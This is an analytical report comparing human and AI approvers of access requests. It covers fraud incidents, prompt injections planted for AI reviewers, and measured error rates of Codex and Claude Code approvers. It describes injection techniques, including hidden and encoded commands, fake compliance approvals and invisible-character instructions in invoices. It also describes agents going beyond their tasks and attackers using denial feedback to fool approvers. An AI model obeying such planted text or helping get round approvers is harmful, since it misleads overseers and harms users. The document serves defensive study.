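Participants also saw some of GPT-4o's decisions on their own tasks, along with its explanations. In 611 cases the model had disagreed with the participant's original decision, and participants now sided with the model 49% of the time. They did so more often when they had allowed access and the model had refused it (60%) than when they had refused access and the model had allowed it (27%). Groschupp and colleagues think this suggests the model noticed things that users missed. It could also mean that a fluent explanation changes people's minds whether or not it's correct, but the study didn't test this with deliberately bad explanations. If so, a manager who reads an AI approver's rationale before deciding could be misled too, because a model fooled by a justification may repeat it in its own words.

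The study explicitly assumes that apps don't try to trick the model. It excludes prompt injection and false statements in an app's description, such as a claim that the app needs constant access to the user's location to work. These are the two attacks available to the dishonest contractor. The 86% therefore measures how closely a model follows ordinary human judgement when requesters are more or less honest, and it may be of very little use for predicting what happens when they lie.

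### Comparing people with models

None of these experiments gave people and models the same false justification. Anthropic compared people and models on identical commands but left out the justification, while Groschupp and colleagues used identical requests but excluded deception. The copying-machine and phone experiments varied the reason but tested only people. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that a model can beat distracted people at spotting a plainly dangerous command, but no direct evidence about whether a convincing lie is more likely to fool a person or a model.

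A direct test would show both kinds of approver the same malicious requests, with and without a false justification, and measure for each

effect of the lie = P(approve | false justification) − P(approve | no justification)

An experiment with human approvers would need honest requests as well as malicious ones, to detect approvers who refuse everything. The malicious requests would have to be rare enough for the approvers to get bored.

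The change in approval rate caused by a lie could be misleading by itself. Anthropic's testers already approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so a lie could have raised their rate by at most 13.6 points. Auto mode approved 11%, so a lie could have raised its rate by up to 89 points. If a lie raised auto mode's rate by 40 points and left the testers' rate unchanged, auto mode would look far more susceptible to lies, yet it would still approve only 51% of the commands. A company choosing between the two should mostly compare their final approval rates.

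A comparison of human and AI approvers should also account for how an attacker would prepare. An attacker can practise on a similar model and reuse whatever works, but can't easily rehearse on a human manager, and wording that fools one manager may fail with the next. A manager can also phone someone to check a request, which these experiments gave people little chance to do, although fraud against company help desks shows that people don't always check.

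## Incidents and field observations

### The Clorox help desk

Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household goods, sued the IT services company Cognizant in California in 2025. Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk since 2013. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 someone phoned the help desk posing as an employee who needed a new password. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives a detailed account of the complaint, which includes transcripts of the calls. The events below are Clorox's allegations, not a court's findings.

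The caller asked for a new password for Okta, a service that employees use to sign in. When the agent suggested connecting to the company's private network, the caller claimed not to have that password either, and the agent reset both. The caller then complained that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In later calls, the help desk repeated some of these resets and changed the phone number that received the codes. The attacker then explored the network, identified an employee in IT security and used the same method to take over that person's account, which had privileged access.

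The caller needed little justification. CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* mentions only the excuse of being "on an old phone", which many honest callers could also give. Clorox alleges that the agent never verified the caller's identity and followed none of the procedure the company had given the help desk in January 2023. Agents were supposed to send callers to a tool that would verify them and let them reset their own passwords. If the tool was unavailable, agents had to ask for details including the name of the caller's manager. They also had to email the employee and the manager after each reset.

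The emails were perhaps the better safeguard because they would have reached the real employee, whereas a well-prepared impostor might have known the manager's name. Multi-factor authentication didn't help because the same help desk could replace the password, the second factor and the phone number, so all three depended on whether one agent checked who was calling.

Clorox took systems offline, paused manufacturing and went back to processing orders by hand. It says it lost $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, and it has received $100 million from insurers. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of delaying the response and failing to restore databases, so even by its own account the phone calls may not have caused the whole loss.

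Cognizant denies responsibility. In a statement in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, the company calls Clorox's security "inept" and says it reasonably performed a narrow set of help-desk services, but doesn't mention the recorded calls. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported on 25 March that a judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue. At such an early stage, a judge normally decides only whether the allegations would justify a claim if they were true.

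The case also shows how an attacker can gain verified attributes. After the resets, the attacker could sign in as a real employee, and an AI approver would have seen that employee's name and role.

### Forged emergency requests

Impostors have used the same weakness against technology companies that hold users' personal data. Police in the United States normally need a warrant or subpoena to obtain this data. Krebs on Security (2022) explains that companies typically comply if the documents look proper and the email comes from a real police domain. When someone is in imminent danger, police can make an emergency data request without a court document. Criminals take over a police email account and send such a request, claiming that innocent people may suffer or die unless the company answers at once. The claim of danger removes the need for a court document and makes the company reluctant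 to spend time on checks.

In *Affidavit and Complaint in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, Homeland Security agent Justin Getz swore in March 2023 that a member of a criminal group had made a series of forged requests. Dissent's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (2022) relays a Bloomberg report based on accounts from three unnamed people. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns companies about such requests. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker* tells one victim's story.

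| Recipient | What the impostor used or claimed | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta, mid-2021 | Forged emergency requests | Gave out customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses | Dissent |
| Discord, early 2022 | A real police account; an emergency involving an 18-year-old's phone number | Complied | Krebs on Security |
| Unnamed platform, February 2022 | A real Bangladeshi police account; extortion and threats to officials | Gave out a phone number, email address and IP address the same day | Getz |
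| Unnamed gaming platform, March 2022 | The same police account; bomb threats and child abuse material | Refused | Getz |
| Unnamed infrastructure company, May 2022 | A lookalike police domain and a forged subpoena; a threat to life | Asked for more information, then gave nothing | Getz |
| PayPal, by March 2024 | A forged international legal request with a case number; child trafficking | Refused | FBI |
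| Verizon | A person posing as police from a non-government address | Gave out a home address and phone logs | 404 Media |

Verizon apparently missed the most basic check, whether the email came from the police. Discord made that check, and told Krebs on Security that the request came from a genuine police account and that it learned only later that a criminal had taken the account over. Discord had not confirmed the request with the police department through another channel.

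That confirmation is hard to get. The United States has about 18,000 police jurisdictions, and the former prosecutor Mark Rasch told Krebs on Security that there is no validated list of who in them may make such requests. A forged request from a real account can look exactly like an honest one, so the two are a practical example of the indistinguishable pairs in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. A company also can't reject every request that it can't confirm quickly, because someone could die if it wrongly refuses one.

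The refusals show that companies could resist, though. The gaming platform rejected a request from the same Bangladeshi account that had deceived another platform 19 days earlier. Getz doesn't explain what gave the impostor away. The infrastructure company asked for more information, which takes an honest officer a little time but may force an impostor to invent more than he can support.

The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the laws a request cites belong to the country it supposedly comes from. It also recommends contacting both the sender and the authority behind the request. Contacting the authority matters more, because a reply to the sender's email would go to whoever controls the account. The PayPal forgery included a case number and legal code, so a request can contain convincing details that companies can check only against an outside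 record.

The users whose data the companies released suffered most of the harm. According to Getz, the group published victims' details and extorted money in exchange for removing them. Companies' losses are harder to see, which may weaken their incentive to check. A Verizon representative nevertheless told the stalker's victim that the impostor had "also victimized us".

In 2025, two members of the group were sentenced to 27 and 25 months in prison for conspiring to break into computers and for aggravated identity theft, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced in *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*. Getz's complaint had connected the forged requests to a different charge, wire-fraud conspiracy, so the details of those requests remain sworn allegations. The evidence for one request is strong, however, because the user data that the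 first platform sent to the police account appeared in a chat between two members of the group about three hours later.

Criminals also sell the means to make such requests. Krebs on Security describes a 2021 advertisement that offered forged requests for $100 to $250 each. Dataminr's *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* describes one from February 2026 for American police email accounts. For an extra fee, the seller offered forged police identification and access to Kodex, a portal through which companies handle legal requests. The advertisement doesn't prove that the seller had any of these. If the seller did have Kodex access, moving requests from email to a dedicated portal doesn't remove the problem, because criminals can steal portal accounts instead.

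### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

There are far fewer documented incidents involving AI approvers. The closest known case is a web page that tried to manipulate an AI system for reviewing advertisements. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the page in December 2025 and published a fuller account in March 2026.

The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts at prompt injection, most of them invisible to a shopper. The hidden text gave the reviewer supposedly new instructions to approve the advertisement and falsely stated that a compliance team had already validated the content. Invented approvals of this kind worked well against the weaker code reviewers in *SEVRA-BENCH*.

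Whoever wrote the page repeated the message in several languages and forms. Some copies were hidden with formatting, others were encoded, and one imitated the structured output a reviewer might return. Different software extracts different parts of a web page, so repetition increases the chance that at least one copy reaches the model. The author also labelled the methods in the code as numbered layers, perhaps because he was working through a list of known tricks.

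Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review, but says further down that it knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in actual use. It doesn't name an advertising platform or report that any AI reviewer processed the page. The page's hidden text does make its author's aim fairly clear.

Even proof that a platform had accepted the advertisement wouldn't show that the hidden command caused the approval. The AI reviewer might have approved the scam without it, or a person might have made the decision. Unlike a laboratory researcher, an investigator who finds a page on the open web has no version without the command to compare it with, and usually can't see the reviewer's answer.

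A platform could easily check the claim about the compliance team against its own records, but it would find it harder to establish whether the glasses worked as promised.

Unit 42 also found smaller attempts to influence an AI system's judgement. Text on a personal website instructed hiring software to rate the site's owner as extremely qualified, and text on a spa's website instructed AI systems to write only praise. Unit 42 doesn't report whether either attempt worked.

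### Scientific manuscripts

Some researchers have tried to manipulate AI peer reviewers in a similar way. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before or without formal publication, contained hidden commands telling AI reviewers to give favourable assessments. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. A co-author of one paper called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper from ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Another academic defended the commands as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers who use AI.

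The defence that these commands were meant to expose lazy reviewers is weak when the commands ask for praise. An author with that aim could have asked the model to include a harmless telltale phrase in the review. A request for a good score benefits the author whether or not anyone discovers that the reviewer used a model.

ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models to write reviews that year. It ruled that a hidden prompt was still misconduct if the author meant it to obtain a favourable review, whether or not it worked, and compared this to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. Nobody can tell from the manuscripts alone whether a hidden prompt worked, because a paper containing one may receive good reviews on its merits or from people who never used a model.

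### Invoices with invisible instructions

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a payment fraud campaign that targeted people and AI agents in the same email. The email-security company Sublime Security observed it on 22 October 2026. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the companies they were targeting. They usually wrote to the financial controller, who manages a company's accounts, and added invented earlier messages so that the invoice seemed part of an existing conversation. A 10% discount that was about to expire gave the controller a reason to hurry.

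The email used ordinary invoice fraud, with false claims about who had sent the invoice and who wanted it paid. The new part was an instruction written in characters that email programs don't display but software can extract. The instruction was for an AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its attachment, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company.

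Forwarding an invoice is a modest action that many companies might let an agent take without asking anyone, but it could change who seems to be asking for payment. If a planted instruction led the controller's agent to forward the email, the accounts department would receive a stranger's false invoice from the controller's own account. Staff might then take the controller's name as a sign of approval, even though the controller had never read the message.

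Trent doesn't report that any agent forwarded an invoice or that any company paid one. Sublime tested the messages on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and others identified the injection and recommended reporting it. A model that left out the hidden text may have ignored it or may never have received it, so these tests don't establish how often an agent with permission to forward email would have followed the hidden instructions.

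The human target did not check with the supposed executive through another channel, and the agent had no rule that an incoming email can't authorise an action. Trent recommends removing invisible characters from messages before a model receives them and having a human control when payments are released. Removing the characters would have stopped this instruction, but the false invoice would still have reached the controller.

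### How common planted instructions are on the web

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a Google study that looked for planted instructions in archives of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The study covered static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections, but not social media. The malicious category of these instructions grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

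A single three-month comparison can't establish a trend, though the number would triple in a year if that rate continued. Help Net Security also doesn't give the underlying count, so the 32% increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The study is evidence that malicious attempts increased, but a company can't use it to estimate how many to expect among its own requests.

The security company Forcepoint searched for web pages containing familiar injection phrases and found attempts to make AI agents send money, including one with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction. Several websites used the same templates, which Forcepoint interprets as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. A search for familiar phrases will miss commands with new wording, and it can't detect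 false claims.

The three most common aims among the web page injections that Unit 42 detected were making the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). The last of these is the closest to manipulating an approver. These are shares of detected attempts, so they don't measure how many web pages contain an injection or how many attempts succeeded. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection against such attacks, so both have an interest in presenting the threat as serious.

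Plain, visible text was the most common way to deliver prompt injections in Unit 42's detections, at 37.8%, although prompt injection is often pictured as mainly a matter of hidden text and clever encoding. Of the techniques for getting a model to comply, 85.2% were what Unit 42 calls social engineering, such as claiming to have special authority or to be running a legitimate test. An attacker who can write in a justification field could use either plain text or social engineering without any technical skill.

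However, web measurements are a poor guide to the number of dishonest access requests. Public archives don't include companies' request forms, and the incentives are different. A contractor filling in a justification field may know that a model will make the decision, and so has more to gain from each attempt than someone who writes a web page and usually doesn't know whether an AI agent will ever read it. But the contractor has also signed in under a known name and could lose the contract, while someone running a scam page can often stay anonymous.

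### Which incidents come to light

These incidents are not a systematic count, and what we can learn from each depends on how it became public. Clorox's case is public because the company had to stop production and then sued. Krebs on Security learned of the forged request to Discord from a hacker who shared it. The gaming platform publicised a fraud it had spotted, and a criminal posted pictures of the request that PayPal refused.

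Attempts to manipulate AI approvers are easier to find than successes. Any researcher can search public web pages for planted instructions, and an email filter can record thousands of them. To discover a success, someone has to connect an instruction to a decision inside a company and establish that the decision was wrong. The approver's log may contain only an approval with a sensible-looking rationale. A company that discovers a mistake may also prefer to keep quiet about it.

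If failed attacks are made public more often than successful ones, the public record will understate how often attacks succeed. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts against AI approvers and 100 succeed. If 20% of the failures and 2% of the successes become public, the record will contain 180 failures and two successes, so the apparent success rate will be about 1% instead of the true 10%.

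For fraud against people, the distortion may run in the opposite direction. Companies have little reason to publicize a help-desk agent's refusal of a suspicious caller, while a successful fraud may draw attention by stopping a factory. Suppose the true success rate is again 10%, but 20% of successes and 1% of failures become public. Out of 1,000 attempts, the public record will contain 20 successes and nine failures, an apparent success rate of 69%. The long list of deceived people and the nearly empty list of deceived AI approvers are therefore not evidence that models are harder to fool. Companies have also used human approvers for much longer, so those cases have had more time to accumulate.

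False claims made to AI approvers are probably the hardest manipulation to detect. A planted instruction stays in the stored request, so a later search may find it if the company kept the original text. A false claim leaves no such trace, which may be why most known attempts against AI systems are planted instructions. To estimate how often false claims succeed, a company would have to check a random sample of its approvals, including those that caused no visible trouble, against evidence that the requesters didn't write.

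## Measurements of AI approvers in use

The developer of an AI approver can estimate its error rate by collecting requests, labeling the ones that should be refused and counting how many of those the approver allows. This rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such figures for their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. In both products, the agent that writes and runs code is the requester, and a second model decides whether to allow actions that could do damage. OpenAI's approver receives the agent's reason for the request, while Anthropic's doesn't.

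### The request in Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit the current project and run commands, but can't reach the internet by default. It has to request approval for anything else. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a model instead of the user. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes this as a change of reviewer that gives Codex no new permissions. Companies can also set fixed rules for some commands, which then never reach the approver. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, these rules allow common harmless commands outside the sandbox and can block specific dangerous ones.

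OpenAI publishes the code for its approver. In the first version, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)* from March 2026, a request to run a command lists the tool, the exact command, the folder, the permissions and a justification written by the agent. In one automated test, an agent wants to upload a correction to a project's documentation, and its justification describes the correction as "reviewed". Nothing else in the test's record shows that anyone reviewed it. The sample verdict approves the upload with the rationale that the user asked for the "reviewed" version, although the user never asked for a reviewed version. OpenAI's programmers wrote this verdict to test the software, so it isn't evidence about the model, but it shows how easily a requester's word can end up in an approver's rationale.

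The approver also receives a shortened transcript of the session, which includes the user's messages, the agent's recent messages, and its tool calls (such as commands and searches) with their results. The original prompt instructed the model to be more cautious if part of the record was missing. Lin (2026), in *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget (#16956)*, corrected a fault that had replaced the whole transcript with a placeholder when the user's messages were too long. Because of this fault, the approver might not see the command and result that explained the request.

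Tool results can include web pages and files written by strangers, so planted instructions can reach this approver as well as the agent. The original prompt tells the model to treat the transcript and the proposed action as untrusted evidence, and to ignore any text in them meant to force approval. In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, Cunningham (2026) also stopped the software from copying the agent's justification into the field that explains why an action needs a retry, which now holds only real error messages from the sandbox or network. Both measures help the model keep track of who wrote what, but the agent's claims still reach it.

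In the March version, the model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and software approves actions that score below 80. If the review fails or takes longer than 90 seconds, the software denies the request, whereas Microsoft's default is to let it proceed. The approver can also check a claim by looking at files itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

### What Claude Code's approver doesn't receive

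Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a narrower set of inputs. The agent can read files, search and edit the current project without review. Most other actions go to the approver unless a specific rule allows them. The approver first gives a quick yes or no, and reconsiders with written reasoning only if the answer is no.

| Part of the session | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
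|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Included | Included |
| Proposed action | Included | Included |
| Earlier tool calls | Relevant ones | Included |
| Results of tool calls | Relevant ones | Removed |
| Agent's messages to the user | Included | Removed |
| Agent's reason for the action | Included in the March 2026 code | Removed |

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the approver into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to a website. The approver never sees the file, but it can still refuse the action because the user never asked for it. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

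Anthropic also tested restoring the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the approver worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Removing the user's messages as well instead gave the fewest misses, but the approver then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and because it restored the agent's messages and the tool results together, the effect of the agent's messages alone is unknown. OpenAI hasn't reported how Auto-review performs without the justification.

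With this design, the approver can't determine where a value came from. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design resists injection. By August 2026, it had software supply some of the missing information. Anthropic reports that the approver now receives verified information about whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, and whether a command would discard unsaved work, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about these things.

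As with redaction in code review, the approver can still inspect the action itself. It also has the user's messages, which are a trusted account of what the user wanted done. An approver for the contractor's request would have no such account unless the company supplied one, such as the project manager's written assignment.

### Error rates

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the approver, which approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

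The 99.1% approval rate for escalated actions comes from employees' sessions in March 2026. OpenAI compared the model's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the figure measures agreement with those users. A model that approved everything would have scored 100%. Some of the remaining 0.9% may be correct refusals of actions that users approved without reviewing them.

Anthropic ran its approver on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and reports a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 wrongly blocked actions if nearly all 10,000 were harmless. The next table shows how often each approver blocked actions it should have blocked.

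| Approver | Test cases | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic injections aimed at running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | Not reported | 99.3% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic injections of all kinds, including deleting or altering data | Not reported | 90.2% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its task | Not reported | 90.3% |
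| Claude Code auto mode | Real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 52 | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 94.3% |

The cases differ too much for the table to rank the products. OpenAI's two injection figures come from the same evaluation, and OpenAI put the lower one in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues say the approver allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, those cases were mislabeled, and correcting the labels would give a more useful figure than omitting whole categories. For an agent that can delete records a company can't restore, 90.2% is the more relevant number. OpenAI also reports 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, but that test gives the approver credit if it would reject any action in a session, so it has several chances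 per session.

Anthropic calls its 17% false-negative rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by its agent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% if 17% means nine misses in 52 cases. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

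In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. An approver for database access would face the same difficulty, since an open ticket for migration work doesn't show whether the work covers customer records.

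None of these 52 cases required a lie. The agent was trying to help and went too far, so 17% may be a poor guide to how often an approver would believe a dishonest requester.

The approver's second look accounts for many of the misses. Using only its quick first answer, the approver missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the second look would let through about 8,100 more harmless ones and about ten more dangerous ones. A programmer would probably accept that, but a company guarding its customer database might not, especially if a person could handle the extra refusals that come from skipping the second look.

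The wording of the rules can matter as much as the choice of model. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (November 2026) compared models built for yes-or-no decisions like these. Given definitions of the rules, OpenAI's entry caught 87.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of permitted actions. With examples, it caught 98.1% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. Perplexity's main model went from catching 86.4% of violations to 98.5%, with fewer false alarms.

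Anthropic also studied ordinary use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work. The approver may also have affected which sessions were flagged.

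A test by the AI safety company Apollo Research better shows how much an approver can improve. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the approver more context about its surroundings. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

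### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 scenarios, kept them hidden from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The table gives the attacks' success rates with and without an approver.

| Agent | With the approver | Without the approver |
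|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Each Claude model was apparently tested on all 720 attempts, since 0.09% matches two successes in 2,160 but no whole number of successes in 720. The Codex figures correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720.

These numbers are a poor basis for comparing the approvers. Almost no attack worked on the Claude models even without an approver, so auto mode had only about two successes to prevent, and a fall from two to zero could be chance. The test therefore provides very little evidence about what Claude's approver would do if the agent did follow a planted instruction. In Codex, attack success fell by more than two thirds, but some of that fall may be due to the sandbox, because the setting without an approver also removes the sandbox.

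The test conditions differed somewhat between models. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. This could have made the attacks more effective against other Claude models, but Anthropic may have trained its newer models to avoid the old one's weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. All of them used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks. The programmer Simon Willison called Anthropic's claims big and wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem for Claude.

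Zero successes don't establish a success rate of zero. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts would be (1 − *p*)^720. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

So on these assumptions the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 240.

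But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. If each scenario always gets the same result against a given model, the repeats add no information and there are only 72 observations, for which the same calculation gives an upper limit of 4.1%. The right limit is presumably between this and the earlier figure, because models vary somewhat from run to run. Combining the three Claude models adds little information, since they faced the same scenarios and come from the same developer.

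Both limits also apply only to attacks like those tested. Nobody revised the attacks after seeing how the models responded, so neither limit covers adaptive attacks.

### Attackers who try again

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 0.42% per attempt, which the result for Claude can't rule out, that chance would be 34% after 100 attempts. For Codex, a rate of 5.83% would give a 45% chance after ten attempts.

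Whether that 45% is realistic depends on how the 42 successes were distributed. They could have come from as few as five scenarios that worked nearly every time. An attacker using one of those five would hardly need to retry, and everyone else would gain nothing from ten attempts. If the successes instead came from 42 scenarios that each worked once, ten attempts would produce a success in more than half of the scenarios. Anthropic published only the average, but a company could learn much more about persistent attackers from the number of scenarios that succeeded at least once in ten runs.

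Some attackers don't need to retry in the same session, because an instruction planted on a popular web page reaches many users' agents, each with a separate approver. If 10,000 agents read the page and the average success rate is 0.42%, the expected number of successes is 42, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are correlated, the actual number can vary more, so the attack might work on nobody for weeks and then on many users after a model update.

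Both products limit retries within a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. As a rough estimate, if each attempt independently had a 5.7% chance of success, the rate at which Claude's approver missed synthetic data thefts, then three attempts would succeed at least once 16% of the time, and 20 attempts 69% of the time. The person who takes over may also approve most dangerous commands, since Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven.

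Feedback from a denied attempt can make an attacker's next attempt more likely to succeed. When Auto-review denies an action, Codex receives the approver's reasons and an order not to seek the same outcome by other means. This helps an honest agent, which goes on to find an acceptable solution more than half the time. An agent under an attacker's influence could use the same reasons to write a better justification, much as revised descriptions eventually got most of the known flaws past automated code reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI watches for agents that try to game the approver. Claude Code also returns reasons for a denial, but its approver never receives the agent's explanations, so the agent has to change the action rather than argue for it more persuasively.

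### Newer versions and OpenAI's position

Trajectory Labs tested versions from July 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that OpenAI had since updated Auto-review in a way that could change the results. Anthropic may have been referring to an update of 5 August, which introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the comparison, and Trajectory Labs doesn't seem to have published a test of the newer version.

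OpenAI's error rates are also out of date. They describe an approver that ran on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI announced in its release notes (2026) that Codex would stop offering that model on 31 August to users who sign in through ChatGPT. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models made better decisions as approvers, so current error rates may be lower.

Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers had found ways to mislead OpenAI's Auto-review into approving commands. They were fixing these cases but didn't expect such a system ever to be fully reliable. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, monitoring and separate identities for agents.

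Anthropic gives a similar warning about high-stakes systems, but it has made its approver the default. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions run by scripts still started with manual approval.

Outside researchers have begun to use auto mode as a baseline, though not always in the form that customers get. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), a paper about a rival approver, kept Anthropic's rules and prompt but ran them on a small OpenAI model, with an agent from a third developer. Its results for auto mode therefore can't be used to check Anthropic's error rates, which depend on the model as well as the prompt.

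## Tests of defences in the prompt and the model

Unlike Claude Code's approver, an approver for the customer database usually has to read the requester's explanation, so developers try to make the text safer. They can clean it, mark it as untrusted or screen it for commands. They can also train the model to ignore any commands that get through.

### Cleaning the text

Text cleaning removes whatever a human reader wouldn't see. The design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* starts by recording a hash of the submitted file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Software then reads every layer of the document, including comments, metadata and earlier revisions, and keeps only the visible text and the section structure. It deletes invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, and flags wording that resembles instructions to the evaluator.

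The software also reports what it found to the human panel that makes the funding decision. Such reports would matter for access requests too, because a hidden command is strong evidence of dishonesty. If software only deleted the command from an otherwise convincing justification, the approver might grant the request and nobody would learn of the attempt.

A plain-text justification field has no fonts, comments or metadata, so cleaning it mostly means removing invisible characters, like those in the invoice emails of October 2026. Removing them can damage legitimate text, since ordinary Persian spelling uses a zero-width character. The grant design can't cover every hiding place, as its author accepts. Cleaning also doesn't remove commands in plain view, and plain text was the most common delivery method among the injections Unit 42 detected on the web.

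### Marking the text as untrusted

Spotlighting leaves the contractor's words in place but shows the model where they came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts markers around the justification, and the operator instructs the model in the prompt not to obey anything between them. Marking inserts a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space. Encoding converts the text into a different representation, which the model must decode before using it.

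In the original tests, spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). But a contractor who knows a fixed marker can imitate it, so a company would need to vary the marker.

Google tested a defence for Gemini that inserts special tokens into an email's sender, subject and body every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the tokens breaking up the words of the attack, which makes the model less likely to respond to them. If so, the defence works more by garbling commands than by helping the model tell who wrote them.

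Later results for spotlighting were much worse. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AI agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four fixed attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time on average without a defence and 18.3% with spotlighting. The model already ignored the two most familiar attacks almost every time, so spotlighting had little to prevent in those cases. But an attack posing as a message from the user succeeded 33.0% of the time without spotlighting and 34.8% with it.

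### Screening with a detector

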